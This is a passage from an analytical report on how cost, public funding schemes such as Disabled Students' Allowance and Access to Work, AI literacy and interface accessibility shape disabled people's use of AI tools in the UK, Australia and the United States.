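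A disabled household needs e^(−c/b) times the income of a non-disabled household to reach the same score. If b is 2 and c is −0.5, for example, the factor is e^0.25, or about 1.28. A disabled household would then need about £2,570 a month to live as well as a non-disabled household does on £2,000, an extra cost of about £570.

The method can overstate the cost of disability if disabled households are worse off for some other reason. A man who earned little for 20 years before he became disabled may have no savings, and the regression would treat his lack of savings as a cost of his disability. The result also depends on which things the researcher counts.

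Begley, in *Family Fund Digitally Excluded research report*, puts the extra cost of disability for a UK household at over £1,000 a month, without giving a method. A household with an income of £2,400 a month and an extra cost of £1,000 lives about as well as a non-disabled household on £1,400. The £70 budget would take up 5 percent of that £1,400, compared with 2.9 percent of the full £2,400. This counts the £20 AI subscription twice if the household bought it because of the disability, since the £1,000 would already include it, but the effect on the result is small.

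The Australian scores have the same problem, because a disabled and a non-disabled household with the same income get the same affordability score even if the disabled household spends much of its income on taxis and carers. The true gap in affordability is therefore probably wider than 15 or 16 points.

AI could also reduce the extra cost. If a free app reads a blind man's letters and he no longer pays someone to do it, he needs less money to live as well as before.

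### Do poorer users get worse AI?

Researchers often argue that poorer people end up with worse AI. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about health information in *Development of an Equity-Centered Sociotechnical Architecture for Generative AI Integration*. They write that the most capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often require a subscription, so disadvantaged people have to use older free models, which reason less well and are more likely to make up medical facts.

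The article's examples of "premium" models were GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year later. By the time the article appeared in September 2026, free users had had better models for more than two years. In May 2024 OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, which matched or beat GPT-4 on most tests, and a month later Anthropic gave its free users Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better than Claude 3 Opus. The article is also a viewpoint piece with no data of its own on what poorer users use.

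Companies still keep their strongest models and highest usage limits for people who pay. Free users get better models over time, but subscribers do too, so the gap may never close. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Once a free model can read the number on a bus well enough, a better one adds nothing, but a stronger model might continue to help with a letter appealing against a benefits decision.

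Usage limits affect some disabled people more than other users. A sighted person might send a chatbot two photos a week, while a blind person might send 30 in a day and reach the limit. Specialist apps such as Be My AI help because they describe images for free outside the main chatbots.

Plans also differ in whether they show adverts. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a US test of adverts in ChatGPT's free version and its $8 plan, ChatGPT Go, but not in its more expensive plans. A screen reader user may have to listen to part of an advert that a sighted user can ignore at a glance. Paying makes less difference to how companies use people's data. OpenAI has trained its models on chats from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user opted out. By default, it has not trained them on business customers' chats.

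The UK government has produced better evidence on free and paid tools, which it compared while looking for savings. The Department for Education's *Assistive software funded through Disabled Students’ Allowance* (2026) consults on which software the government should buy for disabled students in England. For several types of software, including captioning and mind mapping, the department concluded that free tools would suit the vast majority of users. For software that reads text aloud, it concluded only that free products could be enough for many students. For software that turns scanned pages into text, it found that free tools may be enough for students who only need plain text, but not for those who need very high accuracy, have many files to convert, or use a screen reader that depends on the document's structure. It expected most students who currently get this software to need the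 paid features.

The department reached a similar view on dictation. Free tools handle basic dictation, but paid ones let users train the software on their voice, add vocabulary and give formatting commands. The department considered these features particularly important for people whose physical condition makes typing difficult or exhausting. Its findings in favour of paid products are especially credible because it wanted to spend less on software.

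So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Xue and colleagues make. A free tool is probably almost as good as a paid one for someone who occasionally wants a letter explained, but it may be much worse for someone who depends on it all day or has unusual needs. Ford and Ford found that income made little difference to how many purposes Americans who use AI used it for. This fits, because free versions can handle most everyday tasks, but their survey did not measure how well the tools did those tasks or which version people used.

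Free tools can also get worse or stop being free. IHE, which represents independent colleges and universities in the UK, warns in its *Response to DfE consultation on assistive software funded through DSA* (2026) that free software can change quickly through updates or new prices. A student who built three years of study habits around a free app would have little protection if the company started charging for it.

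### Disabled Students' Allowance

Disabled Students' Allowance (DSA) covers the extra costs that disabled students from England face in higher education. It does not depend on income, and students do not repay it. In 2023–24 it supported more than 88,000 students at a cost of £203 million, or about £2,300 each. The maximum for 2026–27 is £27,783, according to the government's guidance page *Help if you're a student with a learning difficulty, health problem*.

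Students have to prove their disability before they get any support. Those with a physical or mental health condition need a doctor's letter or report, or a completed evidence form. Those with dyslexia need a diagnostic assessment by a psychologist or a specialist teacher, although their university may help pay for a new one. An assessor then discusses each student's needs and recommends support, and the Student Loans Company decides what to fund. Putting the support in place can take up to 14 weeks, which is longer than a typical university term.

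The government has not decided whether Disabled Students' Allowance (DSA) should pay for general-purpose AI. It already covers specialist software with AI features, such as note-taking apps. In its 2026 consultation, the government asked whether DSA should also fund generative AI that can create original content for academic work. One worry was that students might break their university's rules by using software the government had bought them. The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) classifies DSA software by how it uses AI, to help staff decide what is appropriate in academic work.

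The consultation lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples of writing, research and revision software, three types that the department proposed to fund only in "exceptional circumstances". The lists mix free and paid products, so they do not show that DSA pays for subscriptions to these tools.

The proposals would affect some disabled students much more than others. The department would continue to fund screen readers and magnifiers for students with impaired vision, but would normally stop funding software that reads text aloud to students with dyslexia, autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or mental health conditions. The British Dyslexia Association accepts in *Our response to the Disabled Students Allowance consultation on Assistive Techonology* (2026) that the government should review its spending, but fears a move away from support based on each student's needs.

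Students could also lose a computer. DSA pays for one mainly when a student needs software that an ordinary computer can't run well, which excludes software that works in a web browser. The student contributes the first £200. If a chatbot replaced a dyslexic student's reading software, she might lose both the software and the laptop. The chatbot would be free, but she would need to buy a computer to use it properly. The department acknowledges that it would award fewer computers, but argues that students who don't need demanding software have no disability-related need for a better machine.

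There is a reasonable case for spending less on software. The department cites anecdotal feedback that some students felt overwhelmed by the number of products recommended to them and used none. It also points out that students who learn to use ordinary tools can keep using them in a job.

Some disabled students can't get Disabled Students' Allowance (DSA), including degree apprentices and people on courses shorter than a year. Others may be eligible but never apply. In 2022–23, Asian students made up 15.1 percent of undergraduates but only 8.6 percent of undergraduate DSA recipients, while White students made up 67.4 percent of undergraduates and 74.1 percent of recipients. Because these figures compare recipients with all undergraduates rather than disabled undergraduates, the differences might reflect different rates of disability, or they might mean that disabled Asian students are less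 likely to have a diagnosis or to know about the scheme.

### The decision on spelling and grammar software

In February 2025 the government announced that Disabled Students' Allowance (DSA) would no longer fund ordinary spelling and grammar checkers except in exceptional circumstances. *DfE stops funding spelling and grammar software for disabled students*, an article on the higher education news site Wonkhe, reports that about 36,000 students received this software in 2023, at a cost of £4.5 million to £5 million a year. Grammarly Premium, the paid version of a writing assistant, accounted for 53 percent of the spending.

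The government gives its main reasons in the Department for Education's *Equalities Impact Assessment for the removal of spelling & grammar software* (2025). The department's staff had compared free and paid products and found their spelling and grammar functions similar. Some paid products could also check for plagiarism, but DSA does not fund that because any student might find it useful. Students would still get training on the free software, and DSA would still pay for specialist products, such as medical spellcheckers, for students who could show a disability-related need. The department concluded that the harm to disabled students would be "minimal".

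Critics disputed that the products were equivalent. According to Wonkhe, the free version of Grammarly offers basic corrections, while the premium version rewrites whole sentences and helps with clarity. A group of organisations including the British Dyslexia Association argued that specialist software also gives detailed explanations and reduces mental effort. They objected to the department overruling the assessors who meet each student. They warned that some students would have to buy the software themselves and others would need more human support, which costs more.

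By a rough calculation, the government would save nothing if students who lost the software needed an average of about five more hours of human help. The software cost about £130 per student, and the government's Access to Work scheme pays £22 to £30 an hour outside London for communication support, which can include note-taking. Nobody appears to have measured how much extra help these students have needed.

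Critics also questioned how the government reached its decision. Wonkhe's *Universities are documenting inequality rather than preventing it* calls the impact assessment's definition of "free" ambiguous. The department counts Microsoft Office as free, for example, but it is free to students only if their university has paid for a licence. The article also criticises the department for not involving disabled learners. In October 2025 a minister said that officials had consulted disability experts but had held no recent direct discussions with students, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disabled Students' Allowances* (2025). He added that existing recipients would keep their software.

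Another minister, Janet Daby, gave a different reason for the decision. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disabled Students' Allowances* (2025), she said that DSA does not generally pay for things any student may need, and that ordinary software falls outside the scheme.

If DSA refuses to fund an AI tool because the free version is good enough, students have a case for funding once the company makes that version worse. But if DSA refuses because any student might want the tool, a worse free version doesn't help their case, and the tool becomes harder to fund as it becomes more popular. DSA would probably refuse a ChatGPT subscription for this second reason, however much a dyslexic student depended on it.

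The rule about what any student may need can be defended as fair. DSA ignores income, so paying for ChatGPT would give a rich disabled student something that a poor non-disabled student had to buy. But the rule works badly when students use the same product for different reasons. One student may use a chatbot to save an hour on an essay, while another can't organise an essay without it.

The wider decision was still pending in November 2026. Smith (2026) argues in *Cutting Disabled Students' Allowance software risks a postcode lottery for students* that the cuts would shift costs to universities, which must by law make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. If free tools did not meet a student's needs, the university would have to provide something better, and richer universities could afford to do more. She also notes that the department has set no minimum standard for a free alternative.

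The criteria for exceptions are also unclear. Times Higher Education's *Students ‘may drop out’ if disability support grants cut back* reports that the department held no document defining them. That information came from a request by Chris Purcell, who co-founded an assistive technology company. Smith is a director of the British Assistive Technology Association. Companies that sell this software would lose money from the cuts, so the industry's predictions warrant some caution, as does the department's confidence that free tools will do.

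### Access to Work and employers

Access to Work gives grants to disabled people in paid jobs in England, Scotland and Wales. Eligibility is easier to prove than for DSA, because staff do not usually ask for medical evidence. The grant covers support beyond what a non-disabled person would need to do the job, and beyond the reasonable adjustments the employer must make by law.

The staff guide's general principles don't make clear whether AI subscriptions are covered. A worker might argue that she needs a chatbot because of her dyslexia. A case manager could reply that her colleagues use one too, or that her employer should pay the £20 a month as a reasonable adjustment. At least one worker has been awarded similar software. In *Access to work*, a discussion on the disability charity Scope's forum, an applicant quotes an award that included Grammarly Premium and three years of Read&Write,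 a literacy program. DSA no longer normally funds Grammarly Premium for students in England.

One award does not show what applicants usually receive, and similar applicants may get different decisions. *The Access to Work scheme* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions was trying to make its decisions more consistent. The department had also never measured the scheme's effectiveness quantitatively, partly because it is hard to know what would have happened to people without the scheme.

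Applicants waited an average of 125.6 days for a decision between April and July 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Access to Work Programme* (2026). Staff give priority to people about to start a job. The department is recruiting 480 more people to handle applications and expects to clear the backlog by the end of September 2027. While waiting, a worker with savings could pay about £80 for four months of a subscription, but one with no savings would have to manage without it, perhaps during the first months of a new job.

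New government figures seem to show significant cuts in Access to Work spending, although the Department for Work and Pensions says there is another explanation (Disability News Service, *Access to Work figures appear to show spending cuts*, 2026).

The scheme excludes many of the people with the least money. Applicants need a job that pays at least the minimum wage, so volunteers do not qualify, and people on certain sickness benefits normally don't either. Self-employed people generally need a turnover of at least £6,500 a year, although new businesses get up to three years to reach it. A disabled woman who sells £4,000 of crafts a year might use AI to write her listings and answer customers, but after three years the scheme would generally not help her pay for it.

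Employers can also pay for AI themselves. British government departments have to do so for their own staff, because civil servants lost access to most Access to Work support in 2022. The environment department, Defra, gives disabled and neurodivergent staff full licences for Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI tool, as a reasonable adjustment. In *A thinking partner*, Ede (2026), a neurodivergent manager at Defra, describes using Copilot to turn his rough notes into outlines and summarise long email threads. He checks the results himself.

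Universities also pay for access tools for their disabled staff. At the London School of Economics (LSE), the university and the government share the cost of Access to Work purchases, according to LSE's *Access to Work IT Procurement Guidance* (2025). The university owns any equipment, software and subscriptions bought this way, so a worker who leaves may lose the tool and any vocabulary or settings built up in it. The scheme may pay more for new employees. According to University of St Andrews' *Access to Work guide for line managers* (2025), it covers the full cost if someone applies within six weeks of starting. An employee who misses the deadline because they didn't know about it, or waited too long to tell a manager about a disability, could cost the employer more and find it harder to ask for support.

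### Australia and the United States

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives individual budgets to people with permanent and significant disabilities, whether or not they have a job or a university place. They have to provide evidence from health professionals. Under rules introduced in October 2024, the scheme does not normally cover ordinary phones and internet bills, because they count as everyday living costs. But a participant can ask to swap a support in their plan for a standard phone, tablet or app that they need for accessibility or communication, as long as it works at least as well and costs no more. An AI subscription might qualify if, for example, it replaced some hours of paid help with letters.

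People have to apply to the NDIS before they turn 65. A woman who loses her sight at 70 has to use the aged care system instead, although she may need a visual description tool as much as someone half her age.

In the United States, financial support depends heavily on where a person lives and why they need the technology. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, can pay for a speech-generating device if health professionals document a medical need. A general chatbot subscription does not fit easily into a system for medical equipment, even if someone uses it to prepare what they want to say. Some states fund assistive technology through separate Medicaid programmes for people who would otherwise need institutional care, but these programmes often have waiting lists.

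State vocational rehabilitation agencies help disabled people get or keep jobs. They can pay for technology in a person's written employment plan, so a counsellor who thought an AI subscription was necessary could make a case for it. The person has to show that their disability is a substantial barrier to work. Agencies that run short of money serve people with the most significant disabilities first, so someone with moderate dyslexia may wait a long time.

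Every state also has an assistive technology programme, which demonstrates and lends equipment, passes on used devices and often helps people borrow money for new ones. These programmes can let someone try camera glasses before spending $299 on them, but they help less with subscriptions, because a short loan does not cover a monthly bill.

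## AI literacy and how disabled people acquire it

Even when an AI tool is free and runs on a person's phone, they cannot benefit from it without knowing it exists, and it can mislead them if they cannot tell when it is wrong. AI literacy means knowing where AI is being used, being able to operate the tools, and being able to judge their output and risks.

People can be good at one part of AI literacy and bad at another. A blind man may photograph his post every day and get good descriptions of it from an AI tool without knowing that his bank uses AI to screen loan applications. A law student may be able to explain why chatbots invent court cases and still hand in an essay that cites an invented case.

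### How researchers measure AI literacy

Researchers either ask people to rate their own AI literacy or give them a test. Self-ratings are much more common. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 were self-ratings and three were tests. Researchers have published several more tests since that review.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, used both self-ratings and a test with 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Participants rated how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as that they were skilled in using AI for daily tasks, and answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked which classroom task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new character designs for a video game.

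The teachers' self-ratings agreed poorly with their test scores. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves, and others were about right. According to Verí, correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Verí also pooled three other studies that compared people's overall self-rating with their overall test score. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled figure was 0.055. If both measures follow a bell curve, a pooled correlation this low means that in a random pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale with German-speaking adults, so the correlation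 could well be higher elsewhere.

Bad tests could also produce a low correlation, but they are probably not the main reason here. In two of the three studies, people also took a second test, and scores on the two tests correlated at 0.58 in one study and 0.59 in the other. The tests evidently measured something in common that the self-ratings did not capture.

People can misjudge their own AI skills for several reasons. Someone who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake may think she is good at spotting them. People also compare themselves with those around them, so the most confident AI user in a day centre might rate himself above a software engineer who is aware of the gaps in her knowledge. Many statements on self-rating scales are also vague. "Skilled" could mean able to write computer code with AI or able to ask it for a recipe.

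One weakness of AI literacy tests is that they can reward guessing. infoDOCKET's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* (2025) describes a survey that asked Americans whether each of eight statements about AI was accurate, with "not sure" as an option. The researchers rated people as highly knowledgeable if they got at least five right, which 29 percent of people with graduate degrees and 20 percent of people without a college degree did. But someone who tossed a coin for every statement would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least five right. A person who answered "not sure" could therefore easily score below someone who knew no more but guessed.

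A test can also cover knowledge that people don't need, such as temperature settings, which few people need to know about to have a letter read aloud. Tests that resemble the task seem to reflect performance better. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which US Navy and Marine trainees read about situations where an AI system had gone wrong and had to say what caused the problem or how to fix it. Their scores correlated well with performance in a competition, but the test began as one of the competition's tasks, so some agreement was likely.

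Watching people work with AI is more realistic still, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that the AI does well on its own on many of the tasks researchers use. If a chatbot can explain a benefits letter however badly the user asks, a good result reveals little about the user's skill.

For disabled people, the format of an AI literacy test can matter as much as its content. A long multiple-choice question also tests reading, so a low score from a person with an intellectual disability might reflect the question's wording. A test that asks which of two pictures AI made is unfair to blind people. Self-ratings are also a problem, because some people with intellectual disabilities tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out.

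These problems affect how to interpret the British government survey in which disabled adults were much less likely than others to say they could do most digital tasks without difficulty. If disabled people underrate themselves, perhaps because earlier technology worked badly for them, the true gap in skill is smaller than the reported one. But the question was about difficulty, and people usually know whether they found something difficult. The gap may therefore be a better measure of how hard disabled people find digital tasks than of how much they know.

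### Does using AI make people more aware of it?

Awareness of AI rises steeply with education and income. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in December 2022. For each of six areas of daily life, respondents chose which of four products or services used AI, or answered "not sure". In one question, the right answer was a fitness tracker and the wrong ones included a thermometer. Almost nobody could get all six right by guessing.

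Thirty percent of people got all six questions right. The figure was 53 percent among people with a postgraduate degree and 14 percent among those with no education beyond high school. It was 52 percent in the upper income group and 15 percent in the lower one. Only 6 percent of people who went online about once a day or less got all six right. Disabled people are more likely to be in these low-scoring groups, but the results are not broken down by disability.

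In *Socioeconomic disparities in AI awareness* (2026), Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University, Zhou and Liu analysed responses from 10,087 of the same survey's participants. They examined whether educated and better-off people recognise AI more often because they use it more or because they feel more familiar with it. According to the publisher's press release, *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, familiarity predicted awareness better than use did. Education was also more closely associated with use than income was.

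Wang suggests that people can use AI for years without noticing. Many customers of a streaming service, for example, never learn that AI picks films for them. If so, giving people more AI tools would do little to make them aware of it. Wang and colleagues recommend workshops and outreach campaigns in poorer communities, with plain language and practical examples.

Their method is called mediation analysis. It splits the relationship between two things, such as education and awareness, into a part that runs through some third thing (the mediator) and a part that does not:

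Total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is the effect of education on the mediator, and b is the effect of the mediator on awareness among people with the same education.

Suppose people with a degree get 1.6 more of the six questions right than people without one, and score 0.5 points higher on a scale of familiarity with AI. Suppose also that, among people with the same education, each extra point of familiarity goes with 1.2 more right answers. The effect through familiarity is then 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6 answers, and the direct effect is the other 1.0. If researchers include AI use as a second mediator, they add a second product for it. The word "direct" can mislead, because this effect includes every route the researchers did not measure, such as having colleagues who talk about AI.

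Wang and colleagues had answers from only a single week, so their data fit three explanations of the link between familiarity with AI and awareness of it equally well. Feeling familiar with AI may lead people to notice it. Awareness may also come first, as when a woman learns at work that AI sorts her spam and then feels more familiar with AI. Or an office job could produce both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could follow the same people for several years, or randomly choose who attends a workshop and test everyone afterwards.

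The survey measured use by asking people how often they thought they interacted with AI, so someone who did not know that a music app uses AI would leave it out. Kennedy and colleagues found that 44 percent of people with high awareness said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12 percent of people with low awareness. Some of that difference must come from people with low awareness failing to count the AI they use. The finding that use matters less than familiarity therefore depends on a weak measure of use.

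Ford and Ford, writing for the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, make three other criticisms. The survey's lowest option for AI use was "less often", which groups people who never use AI with people who use it a few times a month. Wang and colleagues also used linear regression for outcomes that are ordered categories, and treated income bands as a continuous quantity. Ford and Ford call the findings "questionable" but say the direction of the effects may be right.

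The criticism about income is fair, because treating income bands as a continuous quantity assumes that each step up has the same effect. In Ford and Ford's own regression, people with household incomes between $25,000 and $50,000 were not clearly more likely to use AI than people below $25,000, while people above $50,000 were 13 to 21 percentage points more likely to. The objection to linear regression seems less serious, since with 10,000 people it usually gets the direction right, and the formula above does not hold exactly in most of the alternatives. None of the three criticisms is as damaging as the uncertainty about causation.

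The data are also old. The survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when "using AI" mostly meant things like recommendations and spam filters. Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI by 2025, up from 26 percent in 2022.

A more basic limitation is that none of the six questions was about an AI tool that disabled people use for access. Someone could therefore answer all six correctly and may still not know that a phone can caption a conversation, while a deaf man who reads automatic captions all day could get the question on spam filters wrong. General awareness of AI still matters in some situations. For example, a deaf applicant who knows that software will score her video interview can ask for another format beforehand.

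Telling people more about AI may not lead them to use it more. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which learning what AI could do changed people's beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. In Ford and Ford's American data, about a third of non-users who gave a clear answer had chosen not to use AI. A workshop might help the other two-thirds more than it would help this group.

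### Social class and the way people write prompts

People of different social classes also use chatbots differently. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States, recruited through the paid-research website Prolific. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower class (steps 1 to 3), middle class (4 to 7) and upper class (8 to 10). The researchers also asked each participant for their last ten chatbot prompts, and collected 6,482 in total.

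Upper-class participants used chatbots more often. Upper- and middle-class participants used them more for writing, coding and analysing data, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and chatting. Questions on the same topic also differed. One lower-class participant asked how to reduce debt, and an upper-class participant asked when to buy a house.

Lower-class users also wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class users and 18.4 for upper-class users. Their wording was slightly more concrete, averaging 2.66 on a scale from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete), compared with 2.57 for upper-class users. This difference is statistically significant but tiny. According to the paper's abstract, lower-class users also wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

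Ford and Ford take richer users' shorter, more abstract prompts as a sign that they know better how to get good answers from AI. The study by Bassignana and colleagues does not support this, because they did not evaluate the answers. They say only that people who use simpler, more concrete language may get worse results if the models respond better to abstract prompts.

There are reasons to expect the opposite. AI companies generally advise people to be specific and give background, which makes prompts longer and more concrete. "Explain this letter about my disability benefit and tell me what I have to do by Friday" will probably get a more useful reply than "Explain this letter".

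The difference in style could also come from the difference in topics. A question about reheating chicken wings contains more concrete words than one about communication between departments, whoever asks it. Topics depend partly on work and equipment. Few people write code on a phone, for example, and while similar shares of all three classes used a smartphone every day, upper- and middle-class participants were more likely to use a laptop daily.

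Researchers could test whether style matters by writing one request in both styles, giving each version to the same model many times, and having people score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. They would need to repeat the test as models change, since newer models are generally better at interpreting badly worded requests.

The study has other limits. People who earn money on Prolific are probably more comfortable with computers than most people, and some may have made up their prompts or had a chatbot write them. The paper does not compare disabled with non-disabled participants.

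If longer prompts do work better, however, some disabled people would need more time than others to write them. The average upper-class prompt is nine words longer than the average lower-class one, and a person who types ten words a minute with an eye-controlled keyboard would need almost a minute to add those words. A chatbot that remembers the user's circumstances, or asks a short question when it needs more detail, might help this person more than a course in writing prompts.

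### How disabled people learn to use AI

Silverman and colleagues report that 92 percent of people in the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) survey of AI users had learned by playing with AI on their own. Thirty-six percent had watched videos, and 24 percent had learned from a friend or colleague. Only 9 percent had learned through training or a job, and 9 percent had taken an online course. These figures were similar for disabled and non-disabled participants.

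Many participants wanted more teaching. Thirty-seven percent said they would prefer an online course, and 26 percent wanted training from their employer. These preferences did not differ by disability.

Formal teaching also seems to be uncommon in Italy. In a survey reported in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 51.2 percent of generative AI users and 76.2 percent of non-users had received no training in AI language tools. Users rated most of their skills much higher than non-users rated theirs, but rated their ability to tell AI-written text from human writing only slightly higher. Practice may build people's confidence in operating AI faster than their confidence in judging it, although people who already felt capable may also have been more likely to start using it.

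In the AFB survey, 10 percent of disabled participants said they had met an accessibility barrier while learning, compared with 4 percent of non-disabled participants. Another 10.5 percent of disabled participants were unsure whether they had, compared with 6.2 percent of non-disabled participants. Barriers can be hard to identify. For example, a screen reader user who can't find a button may not be able to tell whether the developer failed to label it or she is on the wrong page.

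The most common barriers were inaccessible videos and training that was too hard to understand or required a mouse. In a typical software video, the presenter moves a pointer and says "now click here". A blind viewer hears this but doesn't learn which button to click. A deaf viewer needs accurate captions and has to read them while watching the pointer. Blind people and many people with limited hand movement use the keyboard, so mouse instructions don't tell them which keys to press.

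The school where one blind or low-vision participant worked held AI training, but the trainer did everything on a screen at the front of the room. An autistic participant with ADHD complained that learning AI often meant reading technical documentation, which they called "a wall of text". Both disabled and non-disabled participants said AI courses were expensive.

The 10 percent figure is probably too low for disabled people in general, because the survey included only people who had gone on to use AI. Suppose 100 disabled people try to learn, 20 of them meet a barrier, and half of those 20 give up. A survey of the 90 who remain would find that 10 of them, or 11 percent, had met a barrier, compared with 20 percent of everyone who tried. The participants were also unusually well educated, and a person with a doctorate is more likely than most people to get through a long, dense text.

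Employers could teach more people to use AI than they do. About 990 participants in the AFB survey used AI at work, but only about 160 of all the participants had learned to use it through training or a job. At most, then, about one in six of those who used AI at work had learned that way. People without jobs get no training from an employer, and Silverman and colleagues recommend affordable, high-quality training for them.

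Friends and colleagues are the other main source of help. Women were more likely than men to have learned from a friend or colleague (27 percent compared with 17.5 percent), while men were more likely to have learned from videos. Someone who lives alone, does not work and has no friends who use AI has to learn without this help.

Schools and colleges could help make up for this, but better-off students may get more from them too. The British online safety organisation Internet Matters found that 64 percent of children in households earning more than £50,000 a year had talked to their school or teachers about AI, compared with 48 percent in households earning £10,000 to £50,000. In England, disabled students with government-funded software can also get training in how to use it, but only if they have applied for the funding.

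Disability organisations and online groups can teach things that a general course leaves out. A blind beginner needs to know what to ask a chatbot, but also how to make the screen reader jump to the answer and how to stop it from reading the whole page again. Other blind users are often the best people to ask. On AppleVis, for example, blind users of Apple products review apps and answer one another's questions, but a beginner has to be online already to find it.

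Some people learn with help from AI itself. One disabled participant in the AFB survey used it to break assignments into small steps and liked that it never got impatient or treated them as stupid. A person could also learn to use a chatbot by asking it, and Silverman and colleagues suggest offering courses inside the chatbot. This works better for learning to operate a chatbot than for learning to judge its answers. A learner can see at once whether an instruction about a button worked, but a beginner who can't yet spot wrong answers has no good way to tell when the chatbot is teaching them something incorrect.

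### What training achieves

Good training can change what people do without changing how they rate themselves. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) evaluated a workshop that taught students to be more critical of AI. The students got better at managing their use of a chatbot in a science task, but their self-ratings hardly changed and did not predict their behavior or performance. The workshop would have wrongly appeared to achieve almost nothing if it had been evaluated only by questionnaire.

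It is also easy to overestimate what a course has taught. If people leave a pleasant course feeling more confident, a questionnaire will record a success even if they still believe everything a chatbot tells them. Zhang and colleagues describe a two-day workshop after which 25 primary school teachers in Taiwan showed gains in all the areas it covered, including AI knowledge and ethics. With so few participants, it is hard to know how large the gains were. Unlike many people with intellectual disabilities, teachers are also used to learning from workshops.

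The students' results may not apply to disabled learners. A workshop for students can be designed for people who read fluently, see the screen and type easily. A person with an intellectual disability may need shorter sessions, much more repetition and a supporter who can practise with them at home. These changes cost money and could make the results better or worse. Someone who starts with little experience has more to gain from a course, but may also forget more of it if no one helps afterwards.

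The AFB survey can't fill this gap, since only nine of its participants had an intellectual disability and it did not test any training. A useful evaluation would include a comparison group and be based on what people do. For example, a charity could recruit 60 people with intellectual disabilities and randomly assign 30 to take a course now and 30 to take it three months later. Before the second group started, all 60 would use a chatbot to find out what they had to do about a letter from the council, and one of the chatbot's answers would contain a planted mistake. The charity could then compare how many people in each group understood the letter and how many noticed the mistake.

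Planting a mistake also helps when the AI can do the task well by itself, because only the person can notice the mistake. Repeating the task six months later would show whether the skill had lasted. Supporters should join some of the sessions but not the test, or the charity should test people both with and without them. Many people will always use AI with help, so how well they do with a supporter may matter more than how well they do alone.

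### Does conversational AI need less skill?

Perhaps AI literacy will not matter much, because people can now talk to AI in ordinary language. *Generative AI in aging societies* (Seifert, 2026) sets out this argument for older people, but it also applies to many disabled people. Earlier software made users navigate menus and categories. A person who struggles with forms or search engines can ask a chatbot, in their own words, to explain a letter and draft a reply.

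The AFB survey gives this argument some support. If 92 percent of users learned by playing with AI, it can't be very hard to start using it. But these people had succeeded in learning to use it, and most had degrees.

Ford and Ford found that, even among people alike in age, income and several other respects, those with a graduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than those who had not gone to college. One might expect a smaller gap if ordinary conversation had removed the need for skill. But their conclusion that the divide is about skills and not access goes too far. Their survey was online, so it left out most of the people who can't use AI because they lack an internet connection. Graduates may also have more reasons to use AI, such as jobs with a lot of writing.

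One drawback of conversational interfaces is that an empty text box, unlike a menu, shows users almost nothing of what the software can do. Someone with a memory problem may find it easier to recognise a "Read this aloud" button than to remember that a chatbot can read aloud and work out how to ask. A good design could offer a few large buttons for common tasks and a text box for everything else.

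Seifert accepts that a conversational interface makes AI easier to start using, but argues that people still need to know what to ask, what not to reveal and how to judge the answer. He adds that people who have felt excluded by earlier technology may come to AI with less confidence and trust. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure how much easier it has become to start. Chatbots are probably easier to operate than older software, but their output is probably no easier to judge, because a chatbot may give a fluent wrong answer where older software usually gave an error message.

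Judgement matters even more when AI acts for the user. For example, a man with little hand movement could use one spoken sentence to have an AI agent do his weekly shopping, which may save him an hour. But he also has to decide whether the agent may store his bank card details and how much it may spend, notice if it orders the wrong thing, and know how to stop it. Verí lists similar skills, such as limiting an agent's permissions and recovering from its errors, and found no validated test of an individual's ability that covers them all.

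## Which disabled users the tools work for

An AI tool may fail even for people who have the device, knowledge and skill to use it, because its interface doesn't work with their screen reader or switch, or its speech recognition doesn't recognize their speech. These failures affect people with some disabilities much more than others, so a chatbot that saves one disabled person an hour a day may be useless to another.

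### What an interface has to do

A screen reader works from the code behind a page. If a developer draws the send button as a paper plane and doesn't name it in the code, a blind user hears only "button". The command "tap Send" also fails for voice control users, because no button has that name. People with very little movement often use a switch, which they press when a moving highlight reaches the control they want, so every extra control makes them wait longer.

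The main international standard for web accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026) lists WCAG's four principles: people must be able to perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and the code must work with assistive technology. The standard has three levels of strictness, and most institutions ask for the middle one, AA.

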